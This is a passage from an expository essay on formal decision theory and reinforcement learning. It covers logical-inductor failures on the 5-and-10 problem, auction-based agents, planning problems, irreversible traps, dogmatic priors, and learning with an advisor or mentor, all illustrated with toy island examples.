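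Suppose the market kept pricing statements of the form "this distant digit of π is 1" at 0.7, although about half of them were true. A trader could sell one share of each and gain 0.2 per share on average, so its profits would grow without limit. The market therefore has to bring the price close to 0.5 as long as nobody can predict the digits.

The market can also price statements about itself. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below one half. Traders would buy it below that price, because it would be true, and sell it above, because it would be false, so its price approaches one half. A reflective oracle handles a contrarian program in the same way. Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is computable, but it has to simulate more and more traders and is far too slow for practical use.

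### Choosing between 5 and 10

One simple way for an agent to make decisions is to use a logical inductor to estimate the reward from each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed how this method can fail even in a very easy problem.

The agent can take either 5, for a utility of 0.5, or 10, for a utility of 1. It values each action using conditional contracts, which are bets on its utility that are cancelled if it does not take that action.

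Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent's utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes 5 and about 0 if the agent takes 10. No other trader can afford to move these prices, so the agent takes 5. The trader's bet on 5 was right and its bet on 10 is cancelled, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. The agent may keep taking 5 forever.

This resembles the agent that stays on the island because it expects to drown, and the payoffs are the same. Here, though, the agent is wrong about the immediate result of an action, with no later decision involved, and it stays wrong because it never takes the action.

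One reader suggested giving other traders enough money to make the market treat every action as reasonably likely. Sam Eisenstat replied that this would not help, because the harmful trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes 10. He also pointed out that this particular problem can be solved because the agent's program and utility function are known. One can therefore prove that taking 10 gives a utility of 1, and a market that must respect such proofs will price the action correctly. This fix does not help when the agent must learn from experience what an action does.

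The agent can get the experience it needs by exploring. In Garrabrant's version, it takes any action that the market gives a probability below some small number ε. It then learns to take 10 almost all the time. But an agent that makes many decisions will sometimes explore a disastrous action. Another problem, Garrabrant noted, is that an action taken to explore may have different consequences from the same action taken for its expected reward, because others may be less able to predict it.

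He illustrated this with a new utility function:

U = (A + 100 · P(A = 5)) / 1000

A is the amount the agent takes, and P(A = 5) is the market's probability that it takes 5. An agent that always takes 5, and is expected to, gets 0.105, while one that always takes 10 gets 0.01. Yet whatever the market expects on a given day, taking 10 adds 0.005 more than taking 5. When the agent explores, it sees only this difference, because the market sets its price without knowing whether the agent will explore. The agent therefore learns to take 10 and misses most of the available reward.

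Ordinary learning algorithms have a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell and colleagues, 2021) studied algorithms that learn the values of actions in environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. It proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, every action it takes must be the best one given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor fills the box according to the agent's policy, taking both boxes brings a thousand dollars more than taking one, for any given policy. The learner therefore can't settle on taking one box, although that policy earns more. In some other environments, there is a policy that meets the condition, but the learner normally fails to reach it and never settles on any policy. This dependence on policy is different from a change in the agent's later behaviour. The predictor can respond to the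 agent's policy even if that policy never changes and there is only one decision to make. On the island, nothing responds to the agent's policy, and the value of jumping is uncertain only because it depends on what the agent does next.

Garrabrant's second obstacle does involve an agent's later self. The agent sees the result of a coin flip before it takes 5 or 10. If the coin lands heads, the agent also receives up to 100 for being the kind of agent that would have taken 5 after tails, as determined by a powerful predictor that has not seen the coin. As before, the total is divided by 1,000.

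Once the agent has seen the coin, it has no reason to take 5. After heads, it can't change what it would have done after tails, and after tails it gets nothing for its restraint. It takes 10 either way and gets 0.01. Before seeing the coin, it would have preferred a policy of taking 5 after tails and 10 after heads, which has an average value of

½ · 0.005 + ½ · 0.110 = 0.0575

The agent therefore has a reason to bind its later self, even though its goal stays the same and its later self will know more. A Bayesian agent could avoid this conflict by using its original beliefs to choose a whole policy and then keeping to it. According to Garrabrant, nobody knew how to do this with a logical inductor, which has no comparable original beliefs.

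### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem of unobserved actions by judging advice only on the rewards the agent receives. In each of a series of decisions, their boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, programs that recommend an option and promise a reward between 0 and 1.

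A BRIA has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. The agent has to test the hypothesis repeatedly by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests must fall further and further short of what the hypothesis promised. In symbols, if M is the set of rounds in which the agent tests it, the record

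Σ_(t∈M) (reward in round t − promise in round t)

must fall without limit, as measured in the rounds when the agent rejects it.

These conditions are enough to solve the choice between 5 and 10. One hypothesis recommends taking 10 and promises a reward of 1. The agent receives that reward whenever it tests the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times, after which the agent's own estimate must be at least 1. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it has to take 10 in nearly every round.

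Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis has an account that starts empty and receives a small allowance every round, such as 1/(n·i²) in round n for hypothesis number i. Each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent takes the action that the highest bidder recommends, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the reward. The winning bid is also the agent's estimate of the reward.

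Suppose the agent has been taking 5 on the advice of a hypothesis that correctly promises 0.5. The hypothesis that recommends 10 is third on the list. After about 50 rounds, its allowances add up to slightly more than 0.5, and it wins the auction. It pays about 0.5 and receives 1, so it has about 1 in its account and can bid its full promise in the next round. From then on it always wins, apart from occasional tests of other hypotheses. A hypothesis that promised 1 for taking 5 would soon lose its money whenever it won, and would have to wait for more allowances before trying again.

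The allowances ensure that no promising hypothesis stays untested forever, but they also permit some excessive bids. With this scheme, the excess totals at most about 16 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round, and the average keeps falling.

The method also works when the environment contains the agent itself. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, option a₀ gives a reward of 0.5, and option a₁ gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would also know its own choice, and would then prefer the other option. A BRIA does not need to know what a₁ would have given when it chooses a₀. It gets nothing whenever it chooses a₁, so it learns to choose a₀. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to take one box because doing so is followed by larger rewards.

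A BRIA needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, without ever being tested. This is the contrarian argument again, but its consequences here are mild because the extra time needed is small. The theory's main weakness is that its guarantees apply only in the long run, not to any particular decision. An agent that is still testing hypotheses may test a very bad one.

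### Why long plans are harder

A BRIA tries to get the highest reward from its current decision and ignores the effects on later ones. Suppose an agent on the shore can stay for the day and earn 0.3, or set out on a two-day trip that earns nothing on the first day and 1 on the second. Repeated trips would average 0.5 a day. But a hypothesis that recommends staying can accurately promise 0.3, while any positive reward promised for setting out will be too high, because the first day of the trip earns nothing. The agent therefore learns to stay nearly every time. Self-trust makes no difference, because the agent would stay even if it were certain to complete the trip.

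An obvious remedy is to let hypotheses bid for rewards that arrive later, but *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, which Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote after working on the question with Eisenstat, explains why this is difficult. If each step is auctioned separately, a hypothesis may win the first step of a plan and then lose an essential later one to a slightly higher bid. The agent would keep starting plans and dropping them. To prevent this, a hypothesis could pay a single sum for a series of actions and the reward that follows. The designer then has to decide whether the hypothesis must sell its contract if another bidder offers more before the plan is complete.

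Suppose the holder of a contract must sell it to anyone who offers more than the holder paid. On day 1, the agent can take an action that leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder should be willing to pay up to 10 for the contract.

A rival can wait for the coin toss and, after heads, offer slightly more than 10 to take over a contract that is now worth 15. After tails, it does nothing. A first bidder that paid 10 therefore receives about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, so it loses about 2.5 on average. Bidding less would not help, because the rival could then force a sale at a lower price. If another action reliably yielded 8, the agent might choose it, although it is worth 2 less. Gietelink Oldenziel compares the rival to a hyena that steals another animal's prey.

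If nobody has to sell, the hyena can do no harm. But a bidder that starts out rich can buy very long-running contracts and use the steady income from them to keep out other bidders, even those with better plans. Strotz saw a similar disadvantage in precommitment.

Gietelink Oldenziel suggests two possible repairs. The first is to let bidders make offers that depend on the coin. The original bidder could then keep the contract after heads by offering up to 15 for it, but it would have to track many events that it could otherwise summarise in a single expected value. The second is a separate market that predicts such events and shares its predictions with the bidders. This market would need an incentive to predict what matters for the agent's decisions, but if it were too closely connected to those decisions, it could again be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

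Competition between hyenas might also help. If several bidders saw the coin land heads and the original owner received the winning price, they would drive that price towards 15, and the contract would again be worth about 10 on day 1. But this requires at least two well-informed rivals with enough money, which the auction does not guarantee.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest in a footnote that combinatorial auctions, in which participants bid for combinations of items, could optimise across several decisions, but do not work out the details. No one appears to have published a full solution since. There is therefore a computable theory of how a limited agent can learn to make single decisions well, but no equally developed theory of plans that depend on the agent's later actions.

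## Irreversible hazards and distrust of oneself

An agent can refuse a promising action because it doubts its own later behaviour or because it expects danger in its environment. The agent on the island stays on the shore because it expects to stop swimming. Another agent might stay because it expects sharks, which would kill it however well it swam. Wyeth points out that in both cases the agent's doubt keeps it from getting the experience that would show whether the doubt was justified. He finds the self-doubt more jarring because a designer could have built the agent to trust itself, but could not remove the sharks that way.

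### What makes an action a trap

Most mistakes cost an agent some time, after which it can do as well as before. A trap costs it something for good. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes this distinction exact by considering agents that care about an ever longer future. In these terms, action a is a trap after history h if

lim_(γ→1) [ V*(h) − Q*(h,a) ] > 0

Kosoy works with environments that have finitely many states, where the limit always exists.

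Suppose an agent normally receives a reward of 1 a day. An accident that takes away the next ten days of reward lowers its value by 1 − γ^10. This is 0.096 when γ = 0.99 but only 0.001 when γ = 0.9999, so the accident hardly matters to a patient agent. But an action that leads to a reward of 0 for ever lowers the agent's value by 1, whatever γ is.

A missed opportunity can also be a trap. In the original island story, the agent has only one chance to jump, so if it stays, it permanently loses half of the attainable reward.

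### One door, two worlds

An agent can easily avoid traps it knows about, so the difficulty comes from those it can't recognise. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 a day in a room with one door. In the fatal world, opening the door brings 0 a day for ever, starting that day. In the rewarding world, it brings 1 a day for ever. Nothing in the room shows which world the agent is in.

Let k be the number of days that the agent waits before opening the door, and let D be the average of γ^k, counting 0 if it never opens the door. Until the agent opens the door, it has the same experiences in both worlds, so D is the same in both. Compared with the best policy for each world, the agent loses

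0.5 · D in the fatal world and 0.5 · (1 − D) in the rewarding world

The two losses always add up to 0.5, so every policy loses at least 0.25 in one of the worlds. More computing power or more time in the room would not help. In Kosoy's own, starker example, one of two actions earns 1 a day and the other leads to 0 for ever, while in a second world the actions are swapped. Whatever the agent does first, it does badly in one of the two worlds.

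Researchers usually assume this problem away. Some consider only ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Others divide the agent's life into episodes and return it to the start after each one. According to Kosoy, algorithms with good guarantees in the episodic setting eventually enter every trap they encounter. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not for an agent that controls a spacecraft or assists in surgery, if no simulator is accurate enough to train it.

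### Caution that experience does not correct

A Bayesian agent can decide whether to open the door because its prior gives a probability to each world. If it gives the rewarding world a probability of w, opening the door has an expected value of w, and the agent opens it if w is above 0.5. With w = 0.4, it stays in the room and never finds out whether it was right.

This kind of caution is often sensible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until an unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it never switches to 1. With γ = 0.9, the agent should try the uncertain action at the start, because this raises its expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability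 that the action will never switch rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent should give up. This will be a mistake if the switch comes at step 1,000, but the agent has no good reason to expect that.

The same reasoning can preserve a groundless fear. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI never departs from an arbitrary policy π. It starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and defines an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

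While the agent follows π, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so experience never changes their relative weights. The agent therefore always gives ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, this is about 0.91, and departing from π can be worth at most 0.09. The agent will keep to π as long as it expects π to bring more than 0.1.

Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. The agent's belief in a trap is enough to cause this loss, even if the real environment contains none.

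The threat does not always work. An agent that cares only about the next reward ignores it in this prediction task, and an agent that expects almost nothing from π has little to lose by departing. Leike and Hutter mention an exception for ergodic environments with finitely many states, if the agent looks further and further ahead over time. They regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but they have no accepted standard of naturalness to exclude it. A universal prior depends on the choice of programming language, and with ε = 0.1, a prefix of about four bits lets the dogmatic language run any program written in the ordinary one.

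### Agents that try everything

Designers can make an agent explore more than its prior recommends. The usual aim is strong asymptotic optimality, which requires the gap V*(h) − V^π(h) to shrink to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under one further assumption, an agent that achieves this will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

Their proof begins with a lemma that such an agent must try everything. Suppose the agent carries out some plan n times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until someone carries out the plan for the (n + 1)th time, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. This environment is computable if the plan is, and the agent's experience is the same in both. In the imagined environment, the agent could always obtain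 a value of 1 by trying the plan once more, but it never does, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, the agent must keep trying the plan.

Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent's value in the real environment does not approach 1, which they call the No Heaven assumption. An agent that already received nearly the highest possible reward forever would lose nothing by ignoring the chance of something better.

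The theorem then follows from repetition. Let E be any event, such as the agent's destruction. Suppose a recognisable situation keeps arising in which some computable plan of k steps would bring about E with a probability of at least ε. The agent carries out that plan infinitely often, and the chance that E has still not happened after n separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.01, this falls to about 0.00004 after 1,000 attempts. The agent can escape E only if such situations stop arising. When E is destruction, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that escapes in this way as incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world with no means of destroying itself must have lost most of its other abilities too. The description would not fit a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself.

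They prove a similar theorem for weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero. For this theorem, the dangerous situation has to keep arising in a fixed fraction of all steps. The results hold for three known designs even without the No Heaven assumption. One of them, Thompson sampling, picks a hypothesis at random according to the agent's current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. The other two, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn enough from doing so.

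The theorem depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, including very strange ones. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although he could not rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An agent that excludes such possibilities from the start doesn't have to test them, but it then relies on prior knowledge of which experiments are pointless. The theorem also doesn't specify when the disaster would happen, so an agent might do useful work for a long time first.

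### Optimal after a disaster

An agent can be destroyed and still count as asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from the history it has reached. Once the agent has opened the fatal door, V* and the value of anything the agent does are both 0, so the gap between them is 0 from then on. Leike and Hutter remark that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into traps, since acting optimally is easy when its actions no longer matter.

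The result is different when regret is measured from the start. An agent that opens the fatal door on its first day has a regret of 0.5, and nothing it does later reduces this. Cohen and colleagues observe that low regret is much harder to achieve than asymptotic optimality, which makes it more striking that even the weaker aim leads to destruction.

Catt and colleagues knew of this result when they chose to compare Self-AIXI with AIXI rather than with the best policy for the real environment. They write that asymptotically optimal agents die with certainty, which is a slight overstatement because the theorem also allows for incapacitation. The random exploration that Kim and Lee add to Self-AIXI carries the same danger. With two actions and τ = 0.0002, the agent would open the door by accident on one day in 10,000, so its chance of surviving 30,000 days in the fatal world would be about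 5 per cent.

### Separating danger from distrust

Random exploration helps an agent that wrongly distrusts itself, but it can kill an agent that rightly fears a door. Before choosing a remedy, it therefore helps to know how much of an action's apparent cost comes from each source. The following identity, introduced here for that purpose, only subtracts Q*(h,a) and adds it back:

V*(h) − Q^ζ(h,a) = [V*(h) − Q*(h,a)] + [Q*(h,a) − Q^ζ(h,a)]

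The left side is the total loss that a self-predicting agent expects from action a, compared with the best it could do from h. The first bracket is the unrecoverable loss, which remains even if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The second bracket is the conduct loss, which the agent expects because it predicts that it will act less well than it could. Neither loss can be negative. V*(h) is the same for all actions, so a one-step planner always takes the action with the lowest total loss.

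Take the island with a single chance to jump, ignoring delays, and an agent that gives itself a 0.4 chance of swimming. Compare it with an agent that knows the door in its room is fatal:

| Action | Unrecoverable loss | Conduct loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump into the water | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stay on the shore | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Open the fatal door | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stay in the room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

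Jumping has no unrecoverable loss, because the agent can still swim. Drowning is a trap, but the agent enters it by sinking, which has an unrecoverable loss of 1 once the agent is in the water. At the door the agent has no later choice to worry about, so trusting itself more would make no difference.

The table also shows that the agent on the shore accepts an unrecoverable loss of 0.5 to avoid a conduct loss of 0.6. If it would in fact swim, then by staying it loses 0.5 to avoid a loss that would not have occurred.

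The conduct loss equals γ times the expected value, after the action, of the shortfall in Catt and colleagues' argument. Their disputed condition on avoided actions therefore concerns only conduct losses, and an agent could meet it in a world full of traps.

### Distrust without a trap

In every version of the island story so far, the agent fears drowning, which is irreversible. A small change to the story shows that distrust of oneself can also do harm where there are no traps.

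Suppose nobody can drown. The agent earns 0.5 each day on the shore and 0 on the day it jumps. On each later day in the water, it can swim across or float. Floating earns 0 that day and leaves it with the same choice the next day. Swimming across earns 1 that day and every day afterwards, whatever the agent does on the other island. With γ = 0.99, the best possible value is 0.99 on the shore and 1 in the water, even after a year of floating. No action is a trap, because the agent can always reach the other island.

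Suppose the agent now has the self-model from the earlier daily story, but with policies that jump and float for ever instead of policies that jump and sink. In this self-model, only policies that float would jump, so the agent again values jumping at 0 and stays. If someone pushed it in, it would swim, because swimming is worth 1 whatever it does later, and it expects no reward from floating.

After the agent has stayed for long enough to be nearly certain that it always will, the losses are approximately:

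| Action | Unrecoverable loss | Conduct loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stay today | 0.005 | 0.485 | 0.49 |

Staying for one day does almost no lasting harm, since the agent could jump tomorrow. But it makes the same choice every day, and the small delays add up to a loss of 0.49. Most of this appears as a conduct loss today, because the agent correctly predicts that it will not jump tomorrow either. The agent loses as much as it did when drowning was possible, even though here it could have tested itself by giving up a day's reward.

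### When the agent does not know its environment

The identity is easy to interpret when the agent knows its environment. Otherwise, V* and Q* are values under its mixture ξ, and the two losses are only the agent's estimates. If the agent in the room gives the rewarding world a probability of 0.4, it calculates an unrecoverable loss of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from opening the door. The true loss is 0 in the rewarding world and 0.5 in the other.

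An agent can also calculate an unrecoverable loss only because it lacks information. Suppose there are three channels between the islands, only one is safe, and each is equally likely to be the safe one. The agent is sure that it will swim as well as it can. In each possible world, jumping has no unrecoverable loss, because a swimmer who knew which channel was safe would take it. But this agent has to guess, so jumping is worth only 1/3 to it, and it calculates an unrecoverable loss of 0.5 − 1/3, or about 0.17. A map showing the safe channel would remove this loss, even though the sea and the agent's character would be the same.

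A risk worth taking does not appear as a loss. If the agent is sure of itself and gives the current a 0.8 chance of being weak enough, jumping is worth 0.8. That is the best it can expect, so V* is also 0.8 and the total loss is 0, although one such agent in five drowns. The identity measures how much worse an action is than the best available one, but does not measure how dangerous the best one is.

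The split also depends on where one draws the line between the agent and its surroundings. The robot at the nuclear site malfunctions on eight out of ten visits to a contaminated room. If the malfunctions count as its own conduct, entering has a conduct loss of 0.8 and no unrecoverable loss. Hardened AIXI, which treats corrupted actions as a fact about the environment, would calculate an unrecoverable loss of 0.3 and no conduct loss. Either way, the robot should work elsewhere. But an engineer using the losses to diagnose the problem would look for a fault in the robot in the first case and in the room in the second.

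### Remedies for distrust

An agent that plans whole sequences of actions uses Q* instead of Q^ζ, so its calculation leaves out conduct losses. In the reversible story, it would correctly jump at once. If the agent's doubt about itself is justified, however, planning this way only hides that doubt. It also does not help with an unknown door. AIXI plans this way, and the dogmatic prior still keeps it from departing from π.

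Commitment means the agent no longer has to make the doubtful choice. If a boat could tow the agent across, the agent with a 0.4 chance of swimming should be willing to give up anything less than 0.5 for the tow, because staying is worth 0.5 and crossing is worth 1. This works even if the agent is right to distrust itself. Commitment does not help at the door, because resolving to walk through does not change what is on the other side.

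A safe trial can show whether the doubt is justified. Suppose the agent can practise in shallow water, where sinking only means standing up, and that it estimates its chance of swimming as

(successful swims + 2) / (all swims + 5)

The estimate starts at 0.4. After two successful swims it rises to 4/7, or about 0.57, and the agent is ready to jump. The trial is informative only if the agent behaves in the shallows as it would in the deep, so it would not reveal panic caused by depth.

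Safe ways to experiment on the world are harder to find, because one needs to know beforehand which experiments are safe. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents raise children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can break an arm but not its neck, and they hope the child will have learned which risks to avoid by the time they stop. They can do this because they already know which accidents could do irreversible harm.

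### Learning with an advisor

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets an agent use this kind of knowledge without anyone having to write it down. At each step, the agent either acts itself or delegates the step to an advisor. If it delegates, it sees what the advisor does and what happens as a result.

The advisor must never take an action that is a trap, and in every state it must have a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. An advisor can meet both conditions and still perform poorly. Where all actions are safe, for example, an advisor that acts at random meets them, so an agent that always delegated to it could do badly.

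The agent considers N hypotheses, each describing a world and how the advisor behaves in it. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. At the start of each time interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe in all those worlds, because the advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor.

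In the room with the door, suppose the advisor never opens the door in the fatal world and opens it one time in five in the rewarding world. The agent starts by giving the two worlds equal probability, with η = 0.01. Whenever it picks the rewarding world, it would open the door, but the advisor would not do so in the fatal world, so the agent delegates. If the advisor opens the door, the agent gets its reward. If the advisor does not, the odds of the rewarding world fall by a fifth. After 21 refusals, the probability of the rewarding world is below 0.01, so the agent drops that hypothesis and stays in the room for good.

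In the fatal world, this agent loses nothing. In the rewarding world, it usually gets through the door within a few delegations, though there is a 0.9 per cent chance that the advisor refuses 21 times in a row and the agent wrongly gives up. Without an advisor, every policy lost at least 0.25 in one of the worlds. The advisor helps because the agent can learn about the door from the advisor's choices, rather than only by opening it.

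Kosoy proves in general that, for this method, with everything else fixed and γ close enough to 1, the agent's regret is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks 10,000 times as far ahead, the bound on regret falls to a tenth, while the agent makes about ten times as many requests for help over its whole life. The bound covers regret from the beginning, so an agent cannot satisfy it by falling into a trap and then making the best of it.

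The guarantee covers only finitely many hypotheses about worlds with finitely many states and actions, and the designer has to set η and the length of the intervals in advance to suit γ. Multiplying the number of hypotheses by ten also makes the bound more than thirty times as large.

### A mentor who explores for the agent

Cohen and colleagues use advice in a much wider class of worlds. Their agent, called Mentee, considers every computable environment and a list of policies its mentor might be following. When it acts for itself, it chooses the plan that looks best under its current beliefs. It leaves all exploration to the mentor, and it is more likely to let the mentor act when it expects to learn more from watching for a while.

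Mentee's prior contains only finite uncertainty, so it has a finite amount to learn, and its probability of handing over to the mentor goes to zero. Its predictions about the results of the mentor's policy become accurate, and if it were getting less reward than that policy would, it would detect this and change its behaviour. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided that its lists include the real environment and the mentor's real policy and that its planning horizon stays bounded. It may also do better than the mentor.

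They tested a version of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random while avoiding them. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor, and let the mentor act on only about 7 per cent of steps. It also did better than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which all explored until they fell into traps. Those agents had no access to the mentor's knowledge, so the comparison shows how much that knowledge helped, not that Mentee learns better from the same information.

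Mentee's guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's in one important way, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from whatever history Mentee has reached. If Mentee walks into a trap, the guarantee still holds, since the mentor could do nothing useful from there either. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe. Mentee may still destroy itself while doing what it believes is best, if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

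They also consider a mentor who watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. They prefer this arrangement if the mentor can recognise every danger as it arises, because it interferes least with the agent. But a mentor may have avoided some disasters only because it never thought of the actions that lead to them, so it might fail to stop an agent that tried those actions.

### Doubts about the world and oneself together

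Kosoy's agent and Mentee both plan whole policies for themselves, so neither has to predict its own later behaviour. A self-predicting agent could also use an advisor, but it would mostly learn about the world.

Suppose the agent on the island thinks there is an even chance of sharks, which would certainly kill it, and an independent 0.4 chance that it would swim. Jumping is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If it watches a mentor cross safely and concludes that there are no sharks, the value rises to 0.4, which is still less than the 0.5 it gets by staying. Seeing the mentor swim gives the agent no evidence about whether it would swim itself. An agent that counted the mentor's success as its own could become overconfident, just as AIQI became too cautious when it learned from the record of a policy that handled bold starts badly.

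Practice alone would not be enough either. Two successful swims in the shallows raise the agent's chance of swimming to 4/7, but jumping is still worth only about 0.29 because there may be sharks. After both the mentor's crossing and the practice, jumping is worth 0.57, so the agent jumps.
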